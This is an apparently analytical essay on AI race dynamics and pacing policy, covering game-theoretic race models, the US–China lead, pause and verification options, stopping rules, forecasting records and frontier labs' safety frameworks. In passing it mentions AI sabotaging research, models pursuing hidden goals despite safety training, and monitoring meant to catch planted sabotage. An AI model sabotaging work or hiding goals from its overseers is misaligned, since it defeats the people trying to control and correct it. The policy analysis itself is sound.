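*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams building AI each choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. A team's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI will be safe. The team whose skill minus safety level is highest finishes first. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

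Take two teams that know each other's skill. The leader is ahead by 0.3, and *e* is 0.5.

1. If the leader chooses full safety, the follower can win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.7. This is worth almost 0.7 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5, so it cuts.
2. The leader has to lower its safety level to stay ahead.
3. Once the leader is down to 0.6, the follower could win only by going below 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the follower stops trying.

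The leader wins, but with a 40 percent chance of disaster. The expected payoffs are 0.6 for the leader and 0.3 for the follower, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both teams had been fully careful.

With two such teams, the winner's safety level is the lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If *e* falls to 0.25 instead, the safety level reaches 1. In the full model, more teams or better information about everyone's progress can increase the danger.

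More recent models examine how market structure affects such a race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), each dividing limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole puts more of them into speed and less into safety, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. They also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

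Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition could shorten an AI takeoff. The paper uses the same takeoff scenario as Gan's work on risk caps, with three companies that share the danger but compete for a commercial prize. Competing, they complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint value would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

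Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by 0.25 percent. A racing company needs a reduction of 8.3 percent, because it bears only a third of the danger it creates and a delay hurts its chance of winning the prize. If one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. By Gan's formula, that company's chance of winning falls from a third to about 1 percent.

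Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed full speed, so these results aren't evidence of how strong competition really is. The common rule also leaves out patients who die waiting. Adding ordinary mortality of 2.5 percent a year would raise its threshold from 0.25 to about 0.46 percent a month. The takeoff lasts 55 months when the threshold is 0.75 percent, so it would still last longer than that at 0.46 percent.

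If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. But foreign rivals could read the findings too.

### The American lead over China

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the American lead in AI capabilities at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress depends on American models and methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give a shorter estimate of about six months in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting development.

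In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. He said that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI. His objection is strong against a long American pause that China ignores, but weaker against a short pause or a partial slowdown.

The main counter-argument is that slower American progress also slows those who copy it. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and they can use or steal American algorithms. If American models stop improving, there is less and less left to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that if a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up, about 80 percent of its progress must come from copying.

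We can use Gan's formulas to estimate what would happen if the United States permanently changed the pace of its AI research. For the table, we assume that China's own research stays at a fifth of today's American pace and that copying closes a constant fraction of the gap each month.

| American speed | Eventual American lead | Time for China to catch up if America then stops |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4.5 months | 7 months |
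| Unchanged | 6 months | 12 months |
| Double | 6.8 months | 17 months |

Doubling America's speed adds less than a month to its lead, because a wider gap gives China more to copy. At half the speed, America would still keep its lead, but with less room for a complete stop later. In this simple model, China overtakes only if America progresses more slowly than China would through its own research alone. The argument for slowing down is weaker if China relies less on copying than these estimates assume.

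Better security could give the United States more time than extra speed would. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies can't yet keep out government hackers, so China might get superhuman AI soon after those companies build it. In Gan's fuller simulation, halving the rate of copying increases China's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

Bessent also assumes that China would refuse to slow down. Mateusz found little evidence by early 2025 that China's leaders were seeking world domination through AI, and thought an American crash programme might provoke the race it was meant to win. Grace adds that if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, China could get a mutual slowdown by proposing one. Neither argument shows that China would accept, but a government can make an offer and find out without first giving up its lead.

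### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to slow frontier developers.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies stop improving their best models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies might still stockpile training data for later, and their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

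*Minimum shares of computing power* would let some development continue. Companies might have to devote 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability work. A company could evade the rule by paying a supposed customer to generate training data for it. It could also describe capability work as safety research. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish their safety research, so that competitors would benefit from any advance in capabilities. But companies might then keep their best code out of the research, making it less relevant to the models that matter.

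A third rule would allow companies to use only *older models for AI research*, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each new model before the company could use it to build the next one. This rule slows progress most when AI contributes most to research, and it delays the point at which AI could sabotage that research. It fails if auditors can't tell which uses count as AI research.

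The last option is a *cap on risk*, enforced by outside assessors with the same access as employees. It slows only work that the assessors consider too dangerous, and it rewards companies for choosing safer designs. The AI Futures Project thinks it would be the best option if done well. But assessors could be wrong or give in to pressure from companies, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked.

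Gan simulated similar rules with China continuing at full speed. The right-hand columns give the chance of a catastrophe anywhere, depending on whether the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff or continues until both have.

| American policy | Danger ends with the first country | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
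| 12-month pause, capability computing power to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Minimum shares | 41% | 86% |
| Older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Cap on risk | 97% | 99% |

The cap and the older-model rule reduce the danger from American AI, but they backfire here because they slow the United States late in the takeoff, when China can catch up with very dangerous systems of its own. This is a serious problem for a fixed cap, but the AI Futures Project would set the cap with Chinese progress in mind and relax it if China accelerated. The last column is discouraging for every policy. An American slowdown protects the world much better if the first country to finish can prevent a catastrophe elsewhere.

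### How pauses can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. If a pause comes too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them could lose credibility. Development might move underground or to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military. Badly written rules might add paperwork without improving safety.

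Some of the dangers are political. Talk of a pause could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and intensify their competition. It could also radicalise some supporters and unite AI companies against safety researchers. The pause itself might cause a recession, or require an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism. It would also prolong exposure to dangers that better AI might reduce. Developers might release an overhang all at once when the pause ends, or the pause might never end.

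Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, so we can't infer much from the length of the list about whether a pause would do more harm than good. One of them has been partly tested. Developers ignored the 2023 call for a pause and no catastrophe followed, yet by 2026 many employees of frontier developers were asking for tools to control the pace. A failed campaign can also do good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

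The risks of a pause depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But that lead may be only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of militarisation and bad rules. A worldwide ban leaves fewer places for development to continue, but it is the most likely to become permanent. A pause that can last longer allows more safety research but may be harder to end.

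### Checking that both sides have stopped

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each may be tempted to continue in secret. Gan models this choice with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly breaks the agreement gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and the race payoff of 1.0 if the other catches it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Detection at that rate is a weak safeguard, since an attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

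Inspectors also have less time to catch a cheat as the pause continues. At the start, a secret Chinese programme would need 12 months to overtake the most advanced American AI. After two years it would need less than six, because computing power keeps growing while AI development is paused. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive and expensive. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months they cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

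If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, but if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. At the original cost, it also can't begin if China is six months behind but has as much computing power as the United States. If both countries also carry out the same verified safety research, the agreement becomes more valuable to them and can last more than 25 months. Gan has no evidence for the payoffs, so the shrinking time for detection is a more reliable result than any of these figures. That result is still a reason for concern about the AI Futures Project's international plan, which includes a five-year pause.

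Inspectors would start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Better algorithms could make training below the limit dangerous, so the proposal also restricts some research, which is harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, might expose secrets and has too little political support today.

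Much of the technology for checking what chips are doing doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often take its place. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that the foreseeable verification problems could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. But governments would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and set up a basic inspection system they could quickly expand.

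An agreement could also limit the total number of chips. In Gan's model, the time for detection shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a limit on chips would make it shrink more slowly.

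## Reaching a verdict when the inputs are disputed

The rule for timing the launch of superintelligence needs three inputs: the risk of launching today, the rate *r* at which safety research reduces that risk, and the yearly loss *m* from waiting. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to *m*/(*r* + *m*). People dispute all three inputs, so anyone who offers a verdict should show how much it depends on each.

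### Changing one input at a time

The table shows how many years it is best to wait when the starting risk is 20 percent. The first row is for people alive today and the second for humanity's survival. The last two rows add a rival, treated as an extra 10 percent chance each year of losing everything.

| Loss from waiting | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mortality (*m* = 0.025) | 0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
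| Background risk of extinction (*m* = 0.001) | 46 | 18.5 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary mortality and a rival (*m* = 0.125) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Background risk and a rival (*m* = 0.101) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Without a rival, the recommended wait depends most on whose interests count. The two moral views lead to waits that differ by 46 years if safety research is slow, but by only about three years if it is fast, and in the fast case both waits are at least two years. Evidence that safety research works quickly would therefore settle much of the dispute over how long to wait, even if people still disagreed about whose interests count.

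The starting risk matters less than the amount of debate about it might suggest. If *r* is 0.2, raising the starting risk tenfold, from 5 to 50 percent, only doubles the best wait for someone who cares about humanity's survival, from 11.5 to 23 years. For people alive today, the best wait rises from zero to 7.5 years.

Adding the rival removes almost every reason to wait, but only because the last two rows assume that a rival's launch would always end in disaster. Let *k* be the yearly chance that the rival launches first and *q* the chance that its launch fails. The risk at which to launch is then

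(*m* + *kq*) / (*r* + *m* + *k*).

With *r* at 0.2, *k* at 10 percent and *q* at 30 percent, the best wait is 10 months for people alive today and 3.3 years for humanity's survival. The first wait falls to zero only if *q* is at least 40 percent, and the second only if *q* is at least 59 percent. In this example, someone who opposes any delay because of China therefore has to believe both that China would carry on and that a Chinese launch would be two or three times as likely to fail as an American launch today.

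### What surveys can supply

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Few chose the extremes of "much slower" (5 percent) or "much faster" (16 percent).

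Researchers were asked to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Their answers are therefore useful for judging the pace of the whole field, but don't show what the researchers would think of a pause in one country.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have moved since 2023, but the earlier question didn't offer stopping as an answer. The pace of development has also changed, so a researcher who was content with the 2023 pace and still wants it would now have to answer "slower".

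Researchers' estimates of the danger depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a median chance of 5 percent that AI advances of any kind would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different group of respondents gave a median chance of 10 percent that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also describes a related study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

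The choice between 5 and 10 percent has only a limited effect on the stopping rule. If *r* is 0.2, it changes the wait that is best for humanity's survival from 11.5 to 15 years, and launching at once is best for people alive today in either case. A millionfold difference would have a much larger effect. Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part in the 2023 survey, which could also bias the results if people worried about AI were more or less willing to answer than others.

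Researchers give different answers when the question is open-ended. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not their main concern. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which they already see. The stopping rule requires the probability estimates, but knowing what researchers worry about most is more useful for deciding which harms deserve attention this year.

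Interviews can uncover why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers. The developers' staff may know more about what their systems can do, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations, and we can't tell which from a head count.

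None of these surveys measured *r*. Asking researchers how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk would at least address that quantity, though their answers would be guesses too.

The public can't supply these technical estimates, but its values bear on how much risk is acceptable. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions were worded differently, and knowing that someone supports slower AI in general doesn't tell us how many years of medical progress they would give up for it.

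### What forecasters got right and wrong

We can check forecasters' records, at least on the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

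The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had also expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

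Todd attributes some of his errors to often forecasting halfway between the old rate of AI progress and the faster rate that began in 2024. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rose from 2 to 4 percent will later rise from 10 to 20 percent in the same amount of time, not from 10 to 12.

Other groups did better on some of the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, people in a survey about 2025 underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. The project's own scenario of very fast progress,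 *AI 2027*, predicted revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion.

These results are a reason to expect AI sooner than a typical panel does. They are weaker evidence than they might seem from the number of failed forecasts, because most of those forecasts failed for the same reason, the faster trend since 2024. Forecasters who correct for that trend could overshoot if progress slows. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on national output or employment.

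An error in forecasting the speed of AI progress doesn't show whether to speed it up or slow it down. If dangerous systems are closer than people thought, there is less time to prepare, which supports slowing down. But the benefits are closer too, so patients may not need further acceleration to receive them.

AI systems now make forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year or two earlier, the professionals usually won clearly. Cheap, good forecasts would help with questions such as when AI will reach a given time horizon.

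The pace question is harder because it is conditional: how much would the chance of catastrophe change if development took a year longer? *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. If governments never impose the delay, nobody can check the forecast for it, and even if they do, nobody will see what would have happened at full speed. Forecasters can build a record on smaller conditional questions, such as whether a month of extra testing finds more faults, but a good record there may not carry over to forecasts about extinction.

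### Getting sceptics and worried people to find their real disagreement

Averaging a sceptic's 1 percent with a worried person's 25 percent gives 13 percent, a figure neither believes. We learn more by asking each of them what they expect to observe and how observing it would change their mind.

For example, the sceptic and the worried person might disagree about whether someone will find, before an agreed date, a model that pursues hidden goals despite its developer's best safety training. The sceptic gives this a 10 percent chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 8 percent if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80 percent chance and would raise theirs to 30 percent. For their present estimates to be consistent, the sceptic must lower theirs to about 0.2 percent if nobody finds such a model by that date, and the worried person must lower theirs to 5 percent.

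The gap between their estimates shrinks from 24 points to 22 if someone finds the model, and to about 5 if no one does. If no one finds it, both estimates would be below 11 percent, so under the stopping rule for people alive today, with *r* at 0.2, both people would support an immediate launch. If someone does find it, only the worried person would want to wait. The exercise turns a general argument about AI into a question that testers can work on, though it doesn't guarantee agreement.

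*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar between countries, starting with a survey of American and Chinese experts about the risks and the best ways to reduce them. It predicts that the answers would currently be contradictory, with no clear majority, but suggests that the survey could still reveal unexpected agreement across borders and that discussion between the experts would bring their views together faster.

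### Acting when people disagree about morality

Observation can't settle the part of the dispute about whether future people count as much as living ones. One way to handle it is to give each moral view a weight and choose the date with the best weighted average. If *r* is 0.2 and the two views get equal weight, the best wait is about six years, compared with 2.9 and 18.5 years for the views on their own.

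This requires a common scale. The six-year answer comes from counting one percentage point of a living person's chance of reaching a successful launch as equal to one point of humanity's chance of surviving to that launch. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is a million times more important would wait almost the full 18.5 years, even if they were only 1 percent sure that future people count at all. The view with the largest stakes then determines nearly every decision, however unlikely it is to be correct.

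A moral parliament avoids some of this. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates bargain. Bostrom suggests that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in such a parliament.

Delegates who bargain can find options that a weighted average of launch dates would miss. Those representing people alive today might accept a longer delay in return for heavy spending on longevity medicine. If that medicine cut mortality by 90 percent, the best wait for people alive today would grow to about 14 years, much closer to what the other delegates want. But the parliament is only a way of thinking, and it doesn't determine how many delegates each view should have.

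### Choices that do tolerably well in every case

Another approach is to use no weights and look for a wait that is never much worse than the best one. For each of the six cases in the first two rows of the table above, the regret of a wait is how much lower the chance of success is than it would be after the best wait for that case. The next table gives the largest regret across the six cases for each of four possible waits.

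| Wait | Largest regret | Case in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 points | Humanity's survival, fast research |
| 2 years | 12 points | Humanity's survival, slow research |
| 5 years | 10 points | Humanity's survival, slow research |
| 18.5 years | 30 points | People alive today, fast research |

Five years is the safest of these choices, although it is not the best wait in any of the six cases. The comparison again treats a point on one view as equal to a point on the other. It also depends on which cases are on the list, because leaving out the case in which a policy fails can make almost any policy look robust. If we include a rival that adds a 10 percent yearly chance of losing everything, a five-year wait with *r* at 0.2 has a regret of 24 to 30 points.

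Some preparations are robust in a stronger sense because they are useful however fast AI progresses. Better computer security protects hospitals from ordinary criminals as well as from AI agents. Technology for checking what chips are doing would allow a later agreement on pace without committing anyone to one now.

### Rules of the form "if this is observed, slow down"

People who disagree about the right pace today may still agree on a rule for what would justify changing it. Sceptics can accept the rule because they expect it never to take effect, while worried people can accept it because they expect that it will.

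The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed this approach in August 2026 in response to a call from employees of frontier developers for tools to pace automated AI research. IFP found empirical support for the employees' claim that companies are close to full automation. It could not confirm or rule out their other two claims, that automation would bring serious risks and that pacing is a good way to address those risks.

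Under IFP's version of pacing, experts first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government encourages it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as making existing AI more widely available, researching AI safety, or protecting society from new capabilities. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today under such a rule, as long as large jumps in dangerous abilities did not come every day or every week.

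IFP also gives five tests for choosing policies now. A policy should concern only serious and irreversible harms, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap or useful even if the danger never appears. It should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. IFP derives 23 recommendations from these tests. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for evaluating AI. CAISI would also write the guidelines on thresholds.

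Some of the recommendations fit the tests better than others. Incident reports and stronger defences against pandemics are useful whatever happens. Seven of the 23 aim to extend the American lead over China, for example through stricter chip controls. IFP argues that a longer lead gives the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks. But somebody who fears that such controls intensify the race would not agree that they do little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

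The main weakness is that IFP hasn't yet said where any threshold should be, and even a simple threshold is hard to apply. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests placed its recent Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent speedup as of August. A rule triggered by faster progress would have taken effect under the first measure but not the second. Under IFP's plan, crossing a threshold would also only lead officials to *consider* moving resources, so a company could cross it and see no change for months.

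Officials may not have those months. IFP uses a doubling time of about seven months for time horizons, which puts a threshold of ten times today's level 23 months away. METR's newer estimate of 3.6 months puts it 12 months away. In Gan's simulations, a late pause sometimes worked only if it began within a period of about two months. A conditional rule therefore needs a threshold well below the dangerous level, so it will sometimes slow development that would have been harmless.

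A complete rule also includes a condition for ending the slowdown. For example, if outside evaluators find AI doing 90 percent of a company's research without human review, the company might have to give half of its research computing power to safety until its monitoring catches 99 percent of planted sabotage attempts. These figures are invented, but they give both sides something definite to argue about. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, experts could reach a consensus in the near future on what would be enough to resume development. Without such a condition, people who fear a permanent ban have good reason to oppose even a short pause.

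### Common errors

Many people treat the present pace as neutral and demand evidence only from those who want to change it. In 2006, Bostrom and Ord proposed a reversal test for this mistake. Under the test, someone who thinks that both a faster and a slower pace would be worse should explain why the present pace happens to be the best one. If they can't, they may simply be attached to the way things are.

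A preference for the present pace can have a good explanation. Companies have signed contracts and workers have chosen careers expecting a certain pace, so any sudden change would disrupt their plans. Bostrom and Ord suggest a second test to separate concern about this disruption from mere habit. Imagine that a chip shortage is about to slow AI progress by a quarter, and that a government can prevent this by building new factories. A person who likes the present pace would approve. When the shortage ends, the extra factories will push the pace above its old level. If the person would not then close them, they apparently didn't object to a faster pace. The same test works in the other direction, with an unexpected speed-up and a rule that cancels it.

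Another mistake is to count only one side, as when a calculation includes every patient who dies during a delay but assumes the delay has no effect on risk, or includes the risk but leaves out the patients. Analogies can do the same. Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence still grow old and die. His own comparison to heart surgery accounts for the disease, but not for the future generations whose existence depends on the outcome.

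People also go wrong by stopping at the first consideration that reverses their answer. In the example at the start of this section, safety research justified waiting 18.5 years for the sake of humanity's survival. Adding a reckless rival cut the wait to zero, and replacing it with a more careful one raised the wait to 3.3 years. An argument that stops at any of these points can sound complete. The sign of this error is that the latest consideration always decides the answer and nobody asks how large its effect is. Hobbhahn and Räuker may be right that some considerations dominate all the others, but finding out which ones requires putting them all into the same calculation.

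The last common error is reasoning towards an employer's interest. Signs of it are that someone's conclusions change with their job, or that every new fact seems to support what their organisation already does. Staff at a frontier developer may easily believe that the world is safer with their company in the lead. People whose organisation depends on donors worried about AI have a reason to find the danger large. Hobbhahn and Räuker thought that discussion with colleagues and advice from funders would correct much of this among people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. But colleagues and funders often share the same interest, so a critic who gains nothing from the answer is a better check.

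A person's interest in a conclusion is a reason to examine their argument more closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. AI company leaders profit when people expect rapid progress, yet in Todd's comparison they predicted it better than the superforecasters did. People can test their own reasoning by writing down in advance what evidence would lead them to recommend something that costs their employer money. If they can't think of any, they may be favoring a conclusion because it suits their employer.

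## How companies and governments judge the pace now

The pace of AI progress results from many separate choices, and nobody decides what it should be for the world as a whole. Executives at each frontier developer decide how much computing power and staff to give capability work, and whether each new model is safe enough to train or release. The companies publish rules for the safety decision. Governments mostly step in once a model exists.

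### What the safety frameworks require

The three leading developers have each written a framework: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025).

| Company | Main question | Who decides | Warning sign in automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Do the benefits of our models justify their risks? | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Progress doubles, or AI could replace all the company's researchers |
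| OpenAI | Do we have adequate safeguards for this model? | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months, or AI outperforms human research scientists |
| Google DeepMind | Have we reduced this model's risks to a manageable level? | Internal governance bodies | AI substantially speeds up AI development, or could automate a research team |

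Anthropic comes closest to asking whether faster progress is beneficial. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If it finds that AI is dangerous across the whole industry but goes ahead because rivals would create most of the danger anyway, it must also set out any benefits of advancing the frontier. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must then approve the report.

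This reasoning takes the rivals' behaviour as given, so it can miss most of the danger. Suppose five companies together create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If any one of them stopped, the others would carry on and the chance would fall only to 9.5 percent. Each company could truthfully report that it adds half a percentage point. Those reports would add up to 2.5 points, but the chance would fall by 10 points if all five stopped. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, but it doesn't have to work out whether the world would gain if every company slowed down.

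Anthropic also treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning sign if automation plausibly caused it and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. For example, if bigger computers and better algorithms used to multiply effective training power by nine each year, they would now have to multiply it by 81. In October, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had accelerated about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so the company may have reached its threshold or may be well short of it.

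In two situations, Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses this threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise a delay when a careless rival is close behind, the case that worries people most. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

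Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped this promise without lowering any existing protection. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the policy's rewrite defends the change but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

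OpenAI's rules concern the safety of particular models. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. However, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

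*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold threshold comes too late. At that speed, seven months would bring almost three years of progress at the 2024 rate. The post also objects that no outside evaluator checked GPT-5.5 for self-improvement ability, and proposes halting when METR's time horizon passes two months. Outsiders could check that threshold more easily. But if the horizon estimate is off by a factor of 2.3, as the re-analysis of METR's data allows, the halt would come about four months too early or too late at the recent rate of growth.

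Google DeepMind's staff have to make a safety case before they release a model with a dangerous ability, and also before they use it on a large scale inside the company if that ability is advanced AI research. This requirement, too, covers the safety of individual models rather than the pace of AI progress.

### Why each company stays at the frontier

Anthropic argues in its policy that careful developers who fall behind lose the ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. It also hopes to influence the industry by example, and there is some evidence that it has, since OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But competition has also weakened promises. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, and OpenAI made an exception for dangers a rival has already released.

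Pachocki gives a similar reason for OpenAI's strategy. Around 2017, the company concluded that progress came mainly from more computing power. It sought far more computing power because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI. OpenAI is now automating AI research for the same reason, but Pachocki stresses that this doesn't mean the whole field should greatly accelerate research, especially in the short term. OpenAI also wants to deliver scientific progress, economic growth and a powerful personal AI for everyone. Google DeepMind introduced its 2025 framework with similar hopes for mathematics, biology and education.

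A careful company that wants influence has a reason to keep up with its rivals, but not to prefer a fast race to a slow one, because it would keep its position if everyone slowed down together. The expected benefits are a reason to want progress sooner, but neither Anthropic in its policy nor Pachocki in the essay estimates what people would lose if those benefits came a year later.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

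Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wanted to make a joint slowdown possible because society "may need the option to buy time" and competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

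The open letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not describe the tools or say what should trigger their use. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says he thinks this restraint let more people sign. Nate Soares objected that the wording played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, the authorities would close it immediately.

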